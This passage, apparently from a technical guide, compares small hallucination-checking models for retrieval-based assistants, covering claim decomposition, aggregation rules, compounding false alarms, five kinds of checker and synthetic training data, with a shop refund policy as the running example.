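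With the minimum, however, one wrong low score is enough to block a good answer. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses the harmonic mean for this reason, because it gives low scores extra weight without letting a single one decide the result. With nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.34 and the answer fails. But if the weak claim scores 0.20, the harmonic mean is 0.69 and the answer passes with the false promise still in it.

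### When the maximum rule fails

The maximum rule assumes that a single document contains all the support for a claim. Suppose the shop's refund page says Gold members may return full-price items within 60 days, and its membership page says anyone who spends £500 in a year becomes a Gold member. The assistant writes, "Customers who spend £500 in a year may return full-price items within 60 days." This follows from the two pages together, but neither supports it alone. If the checker scores the claim at 0.15 against the first page and 0.05 against the second, the maximum is 0.15 and the guardrail flags a sound answer.

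Splitting doesn't fix this, because the link between the pages is Gold membership, which the claim doesn't mention. It would help with "You can return full-price items within 30 days and pay with a gift card", where each half has its own supporting page. For the membership claim, the software has to join the pages and check them as one reference. *MiniCheck* allows for this but found it unnecessary on its datasets. The paper acknowledges that these datasets don't require a checker to combine evidence from distant passages or separate documents, so its results are little help in predicting how often the problem will occur in a real document store.

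Splitting the source into chunks can also let a false claim pass. Suppose one chunk of a long refund policy reads "Refunds are available within 30 days of purchase" and the next excludes sale items. The claim that any item qualifies for a refund scores high against the first chunk, and the maximum rule ignores the second. Exceptions often come a paragraph or a page after the rule they limit, so chunks should follow the document's own sections where possible.

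Each extra document also gives the checker another chance to pass an unsupported claim. If it did so 5 percent of the time for each document, and the errors were independent, the rate across five documents would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

### One sentence with four facts

The airline transcript in *MiniCheck* shows why even one sentence can be difficult to check. The first speaker, Lin, reports the airlines' two excuses. Trippler replies that he believes "those are in their control", then adds, "Weather, I understand", and tells the airlines to sort out their labour problems. The paper breaks the model's one-sentence summary into four facts.

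| Atomic fact | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control | Supported | Lin's report |
| Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control | Supported | Lin's report |
| Experts disagree about weather | Unsupported | Trippler accepts this excuse |
| Experts disagree about labour problems | Supported | Trippler rejects this excuse |

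Three of the four facts are correct, so a checker that judges the sentence by its general resemblance to the source will probably pass it. Splitting the sentence makes the checker judge the third fact separately, but the checker still has to connect the two speakers' remarks. If the software had cut the transcript into sentences, Trippler's first remark might have seemed to support the third fact, because his exception for weather comes in the next sentence.

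*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same kind of error when its splitter left multi-part statements whole. The checker tended to accept these statements when the evidence supported only part of them.

### Whether splitting improves accuracy

In 2024, *MiniCheck* tested whether splitting sentences into atomic facts improved the verdicts. Each claim typically produced two to four facts, so checking it took two to four times as much computation. Splitting raised average balanced accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.1 for AlignScore, but lowered it by 1.4 for MiniCheck-FT5 and 3.3 for the trained version of SummaC. The paper advised against splitting until it brought a clear benefit.

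In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported a result that seems to conflict with this. Their system correctly judged 15 news summaries that one of its models had misjudged alone. Eight of these verdicts depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. The mistakes it caught were mostly single wrong details, such as swapped sides or a wrong time or quantity. The evidence is thin because the dataset has only 57 unsupported summaries, and because AI agents rather than people read the error samples.

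Still, the two results are compatible, because they concern different kinds of splitting. *MiniCheck* mostly split single sentences into facts, while Hobbs and Hinson's eight cases started with summaries of several sentences. Their system also breaks single claims into parts, and it did badly on WiCE, a set of individual claims from Wikipedia. It accepted 71 percent of the supported claims, compared with 88 percent for the single model. In a sample of its errors on WiCE, it often rejected a fair paraphrase or failed to confirm a claim because of a trivial missing detail.

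Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the length of the text and the strength of the checker. On WiCE, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model scored 80.0 percent without splitting and between 71.1 and 76.8 percent with it, depending on the splitting method. AlignScore, a weaker checker, gained about two points with the method that split most finely. On short ChatGPT answers, two of the three splitting methods raised the MiniCheck model's score by about two points, but all three lowered it after the researchers had cut those answers into shorter claims.

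They also joined up to nine single-sentence claims and split the result into different numbers of parts. Splitting single claims into nine parts lowered F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false positives, from 0.94 to 0.85. Splitting nine joined claims into six parts raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.73, but splitting them into nine parts brought it back to 0.62.

Their explanation is a trade-off, which they write in roughly this form:

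gain = A(part) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A(part) and A(whole) are the checker's accuracy on a simple part and on the unsplit text. E is the error from splitting the text and searching for evidence on every part, and e is the error from a single search. In an invented example, E is 0.10 and e is 0.05. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.60 on the whole text to 0.75 on a part gains about 10 points overall, while a strong one that improves only from 0.85 to 0.88 loses about 1.5. The formula fits Hu and colleagues' results, but it is a simplification, and they did not measure the two error terms separately.

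Hu and colleagues list four kinds of splitting error: leaving out context, vague wording, too many fragments, and changes of meaning. When they had a model check its list of claims for these errors and revise it, the balanced accuracy of one method on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent.

Work on claims about numbers also suggests that stronger checkers benefit less from splitting claims. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting these claims improved entailment models by 31.6 percent. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting them into sub-questions lowered accuracy for a model that already reasoned at length, because some sub-questions concerned side issues and led the model away from the main claim.

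Each part also needs the right evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into parts and had annotators pick out the evidence for each part. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged the full rumours. The table gives macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
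|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each part | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts with its own predicted verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with its own predicted verdicts, all the evidence repeated | 0.434 |

The best result is an upper limit, since a live guardrail has neither the correct verdicts nor human annotators to select passages. The last row is closest to a simple pipeline, and its result is much worse than not splitting. But the task was to decide whether rumours were true, and a model combined the parts, so the drop may be a different size for a checker that applies the minimum rule.

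For the shop, this evidence favours checking each sentence against the full policy and splitting a sentence further only where it joins several conditions. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that a checker's confidence correlates strongly with its accuracy, and used that confidence to decide case by case how finely to split.

### How false alarms accumulate

An answer passes only if all its claims do, so small error rates on individual claims compound quickly. One of Hobbs and Hinson's models, used alone, kept about 89 percent of supported claims, averaged over the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets. If its errors are independent, a fully supported answer with n claims passes with probability 0.89ⁿ.

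| Claims in the answer | Fully supported answers that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 10% |

If an answer contained ten claims, the guardrail would block it more than two-thirds of the time even when it had no errors. To pass 90 percent of these error-free answers, the checker would have to accept about 99 percent of supported claims.

False alarms also make a guardrail look better at catching errors than it is. The model caught about 67 percent of unsupported claims. If an answer has nine supported claims and one unsupported claim, the guardrail blocks it about 88 percent of the time, but in about 22 percent of cases it misses the unsupported claim and blocks the answer only because it wrongly flags a supported one. Correcting the flagged claim would then leave the actual error in place.

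Splitting sentences into facts adds to the problem. If each sentence becomes three facts, the checker has to keep 96.2 percent of the facts to keep 89 percent of the sentences. Shorter claims are easier to judge, so it may reach that rate, but splitting helps on supported sentences only if the checker exceeds it.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. All the claims in an answer share a reference and often a subject, so a checker that misjudges one may misjudge others. Correlated errors still average 1.1 false alarms per ten-claim answer, but they are concentrated in fewer answers. Suppose the checker keeps 97 percent of supported claims in four-fifths of answers and only 57 percent in the rest. The average is still 89 percent, but 59 percent of fully supported ten-claim answers now pass instead of 31 percent. If the checker got either every claim in an answer right or every claim wrong,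 89 percent would pass.

Correlated errors are a disadvantage when the answer is wrong, because they make the checker more likely to miss every false claim. Suppose the assistant makes three false promises about "clearance" jackets. With independent errors, the checker would miss all three about 4 percent of the time. But if it fails to treat clearance goods as sale goods, it could miss all three for the same reason, with a probability as high as 33 percent. An operator can't work out this effect from accuracy on single claims, and has to count how many sound and faulty whole answers the guardrail lets through.

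## Choosing the kind of small model

Once an operator has a reference and a list of claims, five kinds of small model can compare them: entailment classifiers, span detectors, generative models that answer yes or no, reasoning models, and decision models. Any of them could reject the assistant's claim that "any item" qualifies for a refund within 30 days. They differ in what they return (a probability, a marked phrase or a written explanation) and in how much computing they need.

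### Entailment classifiers

Most entailment classifiers use an encoder, a language model that reads a text in full and represents it as numbers without writing anything. The software joins the policy and the claim into a single input. In each of the encoder's layers, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on every other token, so the numbers for "any item" in the claim can reflect "except on sale items" in the policy. A last layer reduces all this to one number per class. With z₁ for supported and z₀ for unsupported, the score is

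p(supported) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

If the refund claim gets z₁ = −1.20 and z₀ = 1.24, its score is 0.08. The whole calculation takes one run through the model's layers, known as a forward pass.

AlignScore has 355 million parameters and follows this design. It estimates the probabilities that the source supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open, and uses the probability of support as its score. The open version of HHEM is smaller, at about 0.1 billion parameters, and runs on an ordinary processor. Vectara uses a commercial version for its leaderboard.

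The MiniCheck family also includes small models of this type. Bespoke Labs' description of the family's largest model, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, lists smaller versions based on Flan-T5-large and the encoders RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large. Flan-T5 combines an encoder with a decoder, the part of a model that writes text. MiniCheck-FT5 uses the decoder only to choose between two tokens, one for supported and one for unsupported, so in practice it works like the others.

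Software can easily use a score of 0.08, but a person correcting the answer still has to find the error. Older encoders such as RoBERTa also process only about 512 tokens at a time, so a long refund policy must be split into chunks, which may separate a rule from its exceptions.

### Span detectors

A span detector labels each token of the answer, so it can show where the error is. LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski released in 2025, takes the source, the question and the complete answer as one input. An encoder reads them together, and the last layer then gives every token in the answer its own probability of being unsupported. For the refund reply, the result might look like this, with invented numbers averaged over each phrase:

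| Part of the answer | You can return | any item | for a refund | within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being unsupported | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The software joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a span, here "any item". It could highlight the span for a member of staff or ask the generating model to fix it.

LettuceDetect's two English versions have about 150 million and 400 million parameters. They are based on ModernBERT, a newer encoder that can read up to 8,192 tokens, long enough to fit many policies without chunking. On RAGTruth, the larger version reached an F1 score of 79.2 percent at deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, but only 58.9 percent at marking which part of the answer was hallucinated. Both F1 scores are for the hallucinated class, so they can't be compared with the balanced accuracies reported for other checkers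 on the same dataset.

A span detector reads the whole answer, so the software doesn't have to split it into claims or replace pronouns with the nouns they refer to, such as "they" with "sale items". An operator who needs one score per sentence can use the highest token probability in the sentence.

Some errors have no obvious location, though. Suppose a customer asks about a jacket she bought in the sale, and the assistant replies, "Yes, you can return it within 30 days." The answer is wrong, but it would be correct for a full-price jacket. The detector could reasonably mark "Yes", "can return" or the entire sentence, and annotators would probably disagree too. This may be one reason scores for marking spans are so much lower.

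### Small generative models that answer yes or no

A generative model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software can use one as a checker by supplying the reference and the claim, asking for a one-word answer, and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, provides a template for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B that contains only the document, the claim and a label for each. The model answers Yes or No.

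Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.90 and "Yes" 0.08, with the remaining 0.02 spread over all other tokens. The software ignores the remainder and divides:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90) = 0.082

This is the same formula an encoder uses, with the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" in place of z₁ and z₀. Computing it also takes only one forward pass, because the model doesn't have to generate a second token.

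Almost any model with downloadable weights can serve as a checker in this way. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) did this with two general-purpose models on 37 datasets. Qwen3.8-27B put a median of 99.7 percent of its probability on the permitted answers, so dropping the rest lost very little. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 76.9 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for Gemma-4-E4B, which has 8 billion parameters.

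An application that keeps only the word "No" discards the probability, so the operator can no longer choose a threshold. Bespoke Labs' software returns both the word and the probability. In its example, a document describes students who gather in a library to study for their final exams. The software gives 0.98 to the claim that they are preparing for an examination and 0.01 to the claim that they are on vacation.

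Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has 7.7 billion parameters and accepts documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but its makers advise checking one sentence at a time. Bespoke Labs' product documentation, *Bespoke MiniCheck*, says the model runs comfortably on a consumer laptop. The published licence covers only non-commercial use, so the shop would need a separate agreement.

IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 has 8 billion parameters and also answers yes or no. Bergeron and colleagues note that it can write out its reasoning too, if the operator turns that on. Patronus AI's Lynx takes the question, the document and the answer, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict of pass or fail. It is therefore closer to the reasoning models below than to MiniCheck.

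### Small reasoning models

A small reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a verdict. For the refund claim, it might write that the policy excludes sale items, that "any item" includes them, and that the claim is therefore unsupported. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can use earlier steps in later ones. This could help with the shop's membership claim, where the model can first write that spending £500 earns Gold membership and then look up what Gold members get.

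HalluGuard, a model with 4 billion parameters, generates reasoning about the document and the claim, then a verdict, and then a justification that cites the document. An instruction in the prompt can turn off the reasoning. Bergeron and colleagues designed the model for businesses such as banks, where regulations can require a record of why the software reached a decision and users need to see which passage supports or contradicts a claim.

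In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) applied the idea to a model with only 1 billion parameters, which writes a short rationale and then the verdict. They sorted its test outputs into ten groups by rationale length, and the middle groups were the most accurate. The model tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the document when its rationales were very short, and it rejected too many sound claims when they were very long. Rationale length may not cause these errors, since difficult claims tend to produce longer rationales.

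Writing a rationale takes time, because each token needs its own forward pass. It also makes the verdict less stable. ThinknCheck picks its tokens partly at random, using a standard setting for its base model, so checking the same claim twice can produce different rationales and possibly different verdicts. The software can still read a probability for the verdict, but it depends on the rationale the model has just written. After writing "sale items are excluded, so the claim is false", a model will give "false" a very high probability even if the rationale is wrong.

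### Decision models

Decision models choose from fixed answers instead of writing text. TypeSafe launched the first widely used one, Jev, on 14 September 2026. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Hobbs and Hinson list four competitors released within weeks: Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and Bespoke Labs' Nimble.

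*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, describes their input as a state and a set of typed questions. The state is the material to judge, here the policy and the claim. A typed question has a set of possible answers that the operator defines in advance. Jev has three question types, which TypeSafe calls Noul, Choice and Score. The questions and answers below are invented examples for the refund claim.

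| Type | Possible answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noul | Yes or no | Does the policy establish the claim? | Yes: 0.08 |
| Choice | Up to 255 named options | Does the policy support the claim, contradict it or leave it open? | Support 0.07, contradict 0.86, leave open 0.07 |
| Score | A scale of 2 to 10 described levels | How much of the claim does the policy support: none (1), part (2) or all (3)? | Level 1: 0.30, level 2: 0.62, level 3: 0.08; weighted score 1.78 |

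The Choice question lets the operator separate contradictions from missing information, but it isn't fully reliable. In Deußer and colleagues' tests, Jev correctly labeled 73.9 percent of the examples in ANLI, a deliberately difficult entailment dataset with the same three classes. A single request can contain many questions about one state, so the shop could send its policy once with a question for every claim in the reply. Because Jev answers the questions independently, its answers to related ones might not agree.

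Jev can pick the wrong answer from the list, as it sometimes did in Do Rosario and Atef's test. Almeida's claim that it "*can't* hallucinate" is true only in the sense that it can't invent text or return an answer outside the list.

The makers also advertise the probabilities as native, meaning the model produces them directly. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary language model, whose probabilities for a decision come from a process designed to generate tokens. The difference may be modest in practice. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size or architecture, but *Bongard* (2026) cites an analysis of how Jev's interface behaves, which suggests that the model has the same decoder-only structure as most chatbots. Deußer and colleagues gave the same requests to Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, reading Qwen's yes and no tokens as described above. Jev scored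 78.6 percent on LLM-AggreFact, 1.7 points higher than Qwen.

Native probabilities can also be inaccurate. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the claims it scores at 0.8 are supported. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities on LLM-AggreFact were off by an average of 12.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 across eight pooled yes-or-no datasets. Qwen's were worse, at 20.2 points, but an operator who reads Jev's score of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance that a claim is supported could still be badly wrong.

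Clef, Decider and the larger Nimble each have 27 billion parameters, which is at the upper end of what counts as small here. Smaller decision models exist, but some may be too weak for this job. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) compared several decision models' ratings of how faithful customer-service responses were with reference ratings. Jev's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the reference ratings and Clef's had 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.33 for Clef-Flash, which has 9 billion parameters, and −0.06 for Kev, which has 4 billion.

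Size is probably not the whole explanation. The smaller version of Nimble also has 9 billion parameters, and Hobbs and Hinson report that it scores 77.8 percent on LLM-AggreFact, within two points of the 27-billion-parameter version. Deciding whether a document supports one claim may be easier for a small model than rating an entire response on a scale.

### Detectors that use other signals

Another approach represents the retrieved documents as vectors, lists of numbers in which similar texts have similar values. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) uses it for answers whose support is spread over several documents, such as the shop's refund page and membership page. Compact models handle such cases badly because they have trouble with long inputs and multi-step reasoning. The method analyses how the document vectors relate to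 one another, turns the patterns into features, and gives these to a small classifier. It needs no complex architecture or pre-training.

To test it, Yang and Huang built a hallucination dataset from HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and kept the retrieved texts separate. They report results comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of large language models on this and several other datasets. The approach could help where the maximum rule fails, but vectors often fail to reflect small, important differences. A page that gives customers 14 days would have almost the same vector as one that gives them 30, so the shop should test the method on altered numbers before relying on it.

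Another group of detectors uses signals from inside the generating model as it writes. Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) compares how much attention the model gives to the supplied context with how much it gives to the words it has just written. It computes this ratio for each attention head, one of the many parallel units that carry out attention. A linear classifier then uses the ratios to predict whether a passage is hallucinated. ReDeEP, a later method, also estimates how much the model draws on facts it memorised in training. These detectors add little computation because the generating model has already produced the signals. However, they require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide, and changing the generating model may mean training a new detector. They also measure whether the model used the source, not whether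 the source supports the claim, so they could miss an error when an assistant pays close attention to the refund policy but omits the exception for sale items.

### Whether a checker should reason first

ThinknCheck's results seem to show that a small checker has to reason. The model scored 78.1 percent on LLM-AggreFact. When Rao and colleagues trained another copy with the same examples and settings to give only the verdict, it scored 57.5 percent.

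However, the copy that gave only verdicts had learned little from its training. Its base model, Gemma3-1B, scored 55.7 percent before this training, so thousands of labelled examples had improved it by less than two points. Other small models do well without writing any reasoning. MiniCheck-FT5, with about 0.8 billion parameters, reached 74.7 percent. Anulum's *Benchmarks*, a software maker's page of test results, lists FactCG-DeBERTa-L, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, at 77.2 percent. Bergeron and colleagues report 77.1 percent for the final version of HalluGuard, which does reason and is ten times as large. ThinknCheck's comparison therefore shows that answer-only training failed on that base model with those settings, but not that reasoning is necessary.

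The scores on SciFact, a set of claims about scientific research, also suggest that something went wrong. The answer-only copy got 21.7 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because it reversed many verdicts or wrote answers that the scoring software couldn't read. MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0 percent, so ThinknCheck's 64.7 percent is an improvement over a weak baseline. ThinknCheck also had the advantage of training on LLM-AggreFact's development set, while the MiniCheck models weren't trained on any of that benchmark.

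The comparison is clearer between models of the same size. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Kev-4B, a decision model, against Qwen3.5-4B, a generative model with the same number of parameters. One test was JudgeBench, in which a judge picks the better of two responses to a difficult question. The table shows the results, and its first row is for Kev with a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

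| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| Kev-4B with a checklist | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, answering directly | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning first | 84.0% |
| Kev-4B with a reference answer | 88.0% |

Reasoning made a large difference when the judge had to work out the answer itself, but the median judgment on a laptop GPU took 117 seconds with reasoning, compared with 0.70 seconds for Kev.

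The last row is more relevant to a guardrail. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each question, and Kev only had to decide whether a response agreed with it. With these references, Kev performed about as well as the reasoning model (the four-point difference is not statistically significant). A fact-checking guardrail always has a reference, so it should need less reasoning than a judge without one. The comparison still somewhat favors Kev, because a reference answer gives the solution directly, while a refund policy may state a rule that the checker has to apply to the customer's case.

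*PremiseCheck* (2026) tested decision models on a task closer to fact-checking, in which they compared statements in peer reviews with the scientific papers under review. Jev was as accurate as GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning at checking a single premise against a paper, and took 216 milliseconds compared with GPT-5.5's 5.1 seconds. It did worse than GPT-5.5 at judging whole comments. Only 33 of the 452 premises were false, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models. The pattern still fits Subramanian's results, since checking a single premise against its source takes less reasoning than judging a whole comment.

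Evidence from harmful-content moderation is even less favourable to reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. The version that wrote its reasoning before the label had an average F1 score of 81.35 percent, and the version that gave only the label scored 81.42 percent. LeanGuard, Na's 395-million-parameter encoder, scored 82.90 percent with roughly a hundredth of the computation. The Llama result also shows that a generative model of about ThinknCheck's size can learn to give verdicts without reasoning, at least on this task.

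Na then had a reasoning model write its reasoning again for the same inputs, and the majority verdict changed in only about 5 percent of cases. The model's internal signals also indicated the final verdict from the start of the text. This suggests that the model's answer was usually set before it wrote the reasons. If fact-checkers behave the same way, a justification may still direct staff to the right line of the policy, but it isn't a reliable record of how the checker reached its verdict.

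Reasoning can also make a model catch less when false alarms must be rare. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1 percent of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of the harmful ones and the reasoning model caught 10.1 percent. The two have different base models, so reasoning may not account for the entire gap. But *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini et al., 2025) found a similar trade-off in hallucination detection, where models that reasoned were more accurate overall but caught fewer errors at very low false-alarm rates. A guardrail for long answers has to work at such rates because each claim it checks is another chance for a false alarm.

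Moderation is a different task, and Na expects reasoning to help where a policy takes several steps to apply or combines several rules, as with the shop's membership claim. But a small reasoning model may not handle such claims well. Rao and colleagues also turned school mathematics problems into claims, half of them true, and ThinknCheck classified only 52.2 percent correctly, about chance level. A table lookup or a formal rule is safer for refund dates and spending limits.

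For single claims and a short reference, the evidence favours a checker that answers directly. Reasoning is more likely to be worth the wait when a claim combines facts from different places, or when somebody needs a written explanation. HalluGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 can run with or without reasoning, so the shop could use it only for refund claims that depend on two pages.

### The five kinds compared

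| Kind | What it returns | Locates or explains the error | Size in parameters | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (AlignScore, HHEM, MiniCheck-FT5, FactCG) | Probability that the claim is supported | Neither | About 0.1 to 0.8 billion | Cheapest to run; works without a GPU at the smallest sizes |
| Span detector (LettuceDetect) | Probability for each token of the answer | Locates it, often imprecisely | About 0.15 to 0.4 billion | Reads the whole answer, so it needs no splitting; useful for highlighting and repair |
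| Generative model answering yes or no (Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, Granite Guardian 3.3) | Yes or no, with a probability if the software reads it | Neither, unless reasoning is on | About 7 to 27 billion | Reads long documents; many general models can do it without further training |
| Reasoning model (HalluGuard, ThinknCheck, Lynx) | Written reasons and a verdict | Explains it and can cite the passage | 1 to 8 billion; Lynx also has a 70-billion version | Suits claims that take several steps and decisions that need a written record |
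| Decision model (Jev, Clef, Decider, d1-ultra, Nimble) | Probability for each permitted answer | Neither, but can separate contradictions from missing information | 4 to 27 billion where published; Jev and d1-ultra undisclosed | Answers many questions about one reference in a single request; nothing to parse |

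## Training a checker or adapting it to a field

Most small checkers learn the task from labelled examples, each with a document, a claim and a verdict. Good examples can matter more than model size. *MiniCheck* compared its best small model, MiniCheck-FT5, with T5-NLI-Mixed, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters and about 1.7 million training examples. MiniCheck-FT5 has about a fourteenth of the parameters and learned from 35,000 examples, but it scored 74.7 percent on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 61.0 percent for T5-NLI-Mixed.

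### Why ordinary entailment data falls short

Standard entailment datasets such as MNLI and ANLI pair a short passage with a short statement that a person wrote about it. A model can often label the pair by comparing the statement with one relevant sentence. Sentences from a language model can be much harder to check. The airline summary, for example, has four facts and two speakers. Entailment datasets give a model little practice with such sentences because they rarely require it to check several facts against several sentences at once.

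Real errors would make better training data, but labelling them is slow. When three *MiniCheck* researchers labelled a small sample, they spent about 100 seconds on each example. At that pace, one person would need nearly 400 hours to label 14,000 examples. The researchers instead used GPT-4 to write the examples, with two procedures designed to make the right label easy to determine.

### From claim to document

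The first method starts with about 400 claims from Wikipedia and creates documents to go with them. One claim says that more than 5,000 members of a caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The method handles it as follows:

1. A language model splits the claim into two facts. Fact A is that more than 5,000 members of the caravan were at the stadium, and fact B is that the stadium holds 3,000 people.
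2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only when combined. For fact B, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and the other says that a renovation doubled its capacity.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences in its own words but doesn't state the conclusions. The number 3,000 never appears, so a checker has to work it out.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, leaving out one of the four sentences each time. Without the renovation, nothing in the document supports a capacity of 3,000.
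5. The software pairs every document with fact A, fact B and the whole claim.

These are the labels for four of the documents:

| Document | Fact A | Fact B | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Renovation left out | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Original capacity left out | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Size of the caravan left out | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

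The same claim is labeled supported with some documents and unsupported with others, so a model can't learn the label from the claim's wording. It has to detect which evidence is missing from otherwise similar documents. The method also gets many examples from each claim. Two facts can produce five documents and three claims, which pair into 15 examples, seven supported and eight unsupported.

Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the support for a fact, because another sentence may contain the same information. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the remaining sentence of the pair and the other facts together still support the fact. It checks these few sentences instead of the full document because short texts are easier to judge. This step removed 53 percent of the documents that were meant to be unsupportive, so copying the method without it could produce many wrong labels.

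### From document to claim

The second method starts with about 300 news articles, so the checker also trains on documents written by people. The software cuts each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence. This summary becomes the claim, which a model splits into facts. The software then deletes the chunk's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 checks which facts the remaining text supports. A claim that combines several facts is supported only if the text supports all of them.

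The software also pairs each claim with the article's other two chunks. These may repeat the same information in different words, or cover the same subject without supporting the claim, which gives the checker some harder cases.

Each method contributed about 7,000 examples. Unsupported claims made up 42 percent of the first set and 65 percent of the second. The documents average fewer than 200 words, so they do little to train a checker to find an exception that appears several pages after a rule.

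### What the synthetic examples add

The researchers combined these 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from ANLI, chosen because earlier entailment models had got them wrong. They also trained AlignScore further on the synthetic examples alone. This raised its balanced accuracy from 70.4 to 72.7 percent, although the new data amounted to just 0.3 percent of the 4.7 million examples it had already been trained on.

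They also trained MiniCheck-FT5 without some of its data:

| Training data | Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| ANLI and both synthetic sets | 74.7% |
| Without the claim-to-document set | 72.7% |
| Without the document-to-claim set | 71.5% |
| ANLI only | 59.9% |

The synthetic data is less important than it looks in the last row. With a threshold tuned separately for each dataset, the ANLI-only model scored 69.1 percent and the full model 75.1, so the gap fell from 14.8 points to 6.0. The ANLI-only model could separate many supported claims from unsupported ones, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold. The synthetic data is therefore most valuable to an operator who has no labelled claims for choosing a threshold.

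The elaborate procedures seem worthwhile. The researchers tried simply asking GPT-4 to write a supporting document and alter it, or to insert an error into a summary. Models trained on these simpler examples did badly on held-out examples from the full methods, and one did worse than guessing. This test favours the full methods because it uses their own kind of examples. But a model trained on examples from either full method also beat the existing checkers on examples from the other.

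All three base models did better when trained on ANLI and the claim-to-document set first and the news articles last than when trained on all the data together. *MiniCheck* suggests that finishing with human-written documents keeps a model from adapting too closely to GPT-4's writing.

### Claims that take several steps

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *FactCG* that MiniCheck's examples are still too easy. They used GPT-4o to turn documents into graphs that link people, things and ideas by their relations, then counted how many connected links each supported claim relied on. In MiniCheck's document-to-claim set, 71 percent of the claims needed only one link, compared with 43 to 51 percent of real claims from RAGTruth. Only 6 percent needed three or more, compared with 16 to 25 percent of the real claims.

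Their method builds claims from chains of links. The shop's membership rule is a short chain, from spending £500 to Gold membership to a 60-day return period. GPT-4o would write a claim that mentions all three. To make an unsupported example, it would remove the link between spending and membership from the document and leave the claim unchanged. The researchers made 2,068 examples this way, using chains of three or four links. They added 14,646 more from question-answering datasets by turning each question and answer into a statement.

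They trained the same three base models as *MiniCheck* on its data plus the new examples. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa rose from 73.1 to 75.6 percent, Flan-T5 stayed at 75.0 percent, and RoBERTa lost 0.1 points. With thresholds tuned for each dataset, all three improved, by 1.0 to 3.1 points. Training took between 7 and 32 minutes on four GPUs, so making the examples probably takes more work than training on them.

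A further test suggests that the models still don't combine evidence reliably. Lei and colleagues took supported Wikipedia claims that need more than one sentence of evidence and deleted some of those sentences from the documents. A good checker should accept the claim with the full document and reject it with the shortened one. The DeBERTa version did both for only 34 percent of the claims, compared with 27 percent for the equivalent MiniCheck model. Of the claims it accepted with the full document, it still accepted more than half after the deletions. A shop using this checker for its membership rule could approve a 60-day return period even if the search had missed the page that explains who qualifies.

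*InFi-Check* (2026) builds its training data from planted errors instead of missing evidence. Several language models write and revise a correct claim, which is then turned into nine faulty versions, each with a different type of error. The training set has 15,660 examples, and such data can teach a checker to name the error. *MiniCheck* avoids targeting particular error types because newer language models may make different mistakes.

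### Teaching a checker to reason

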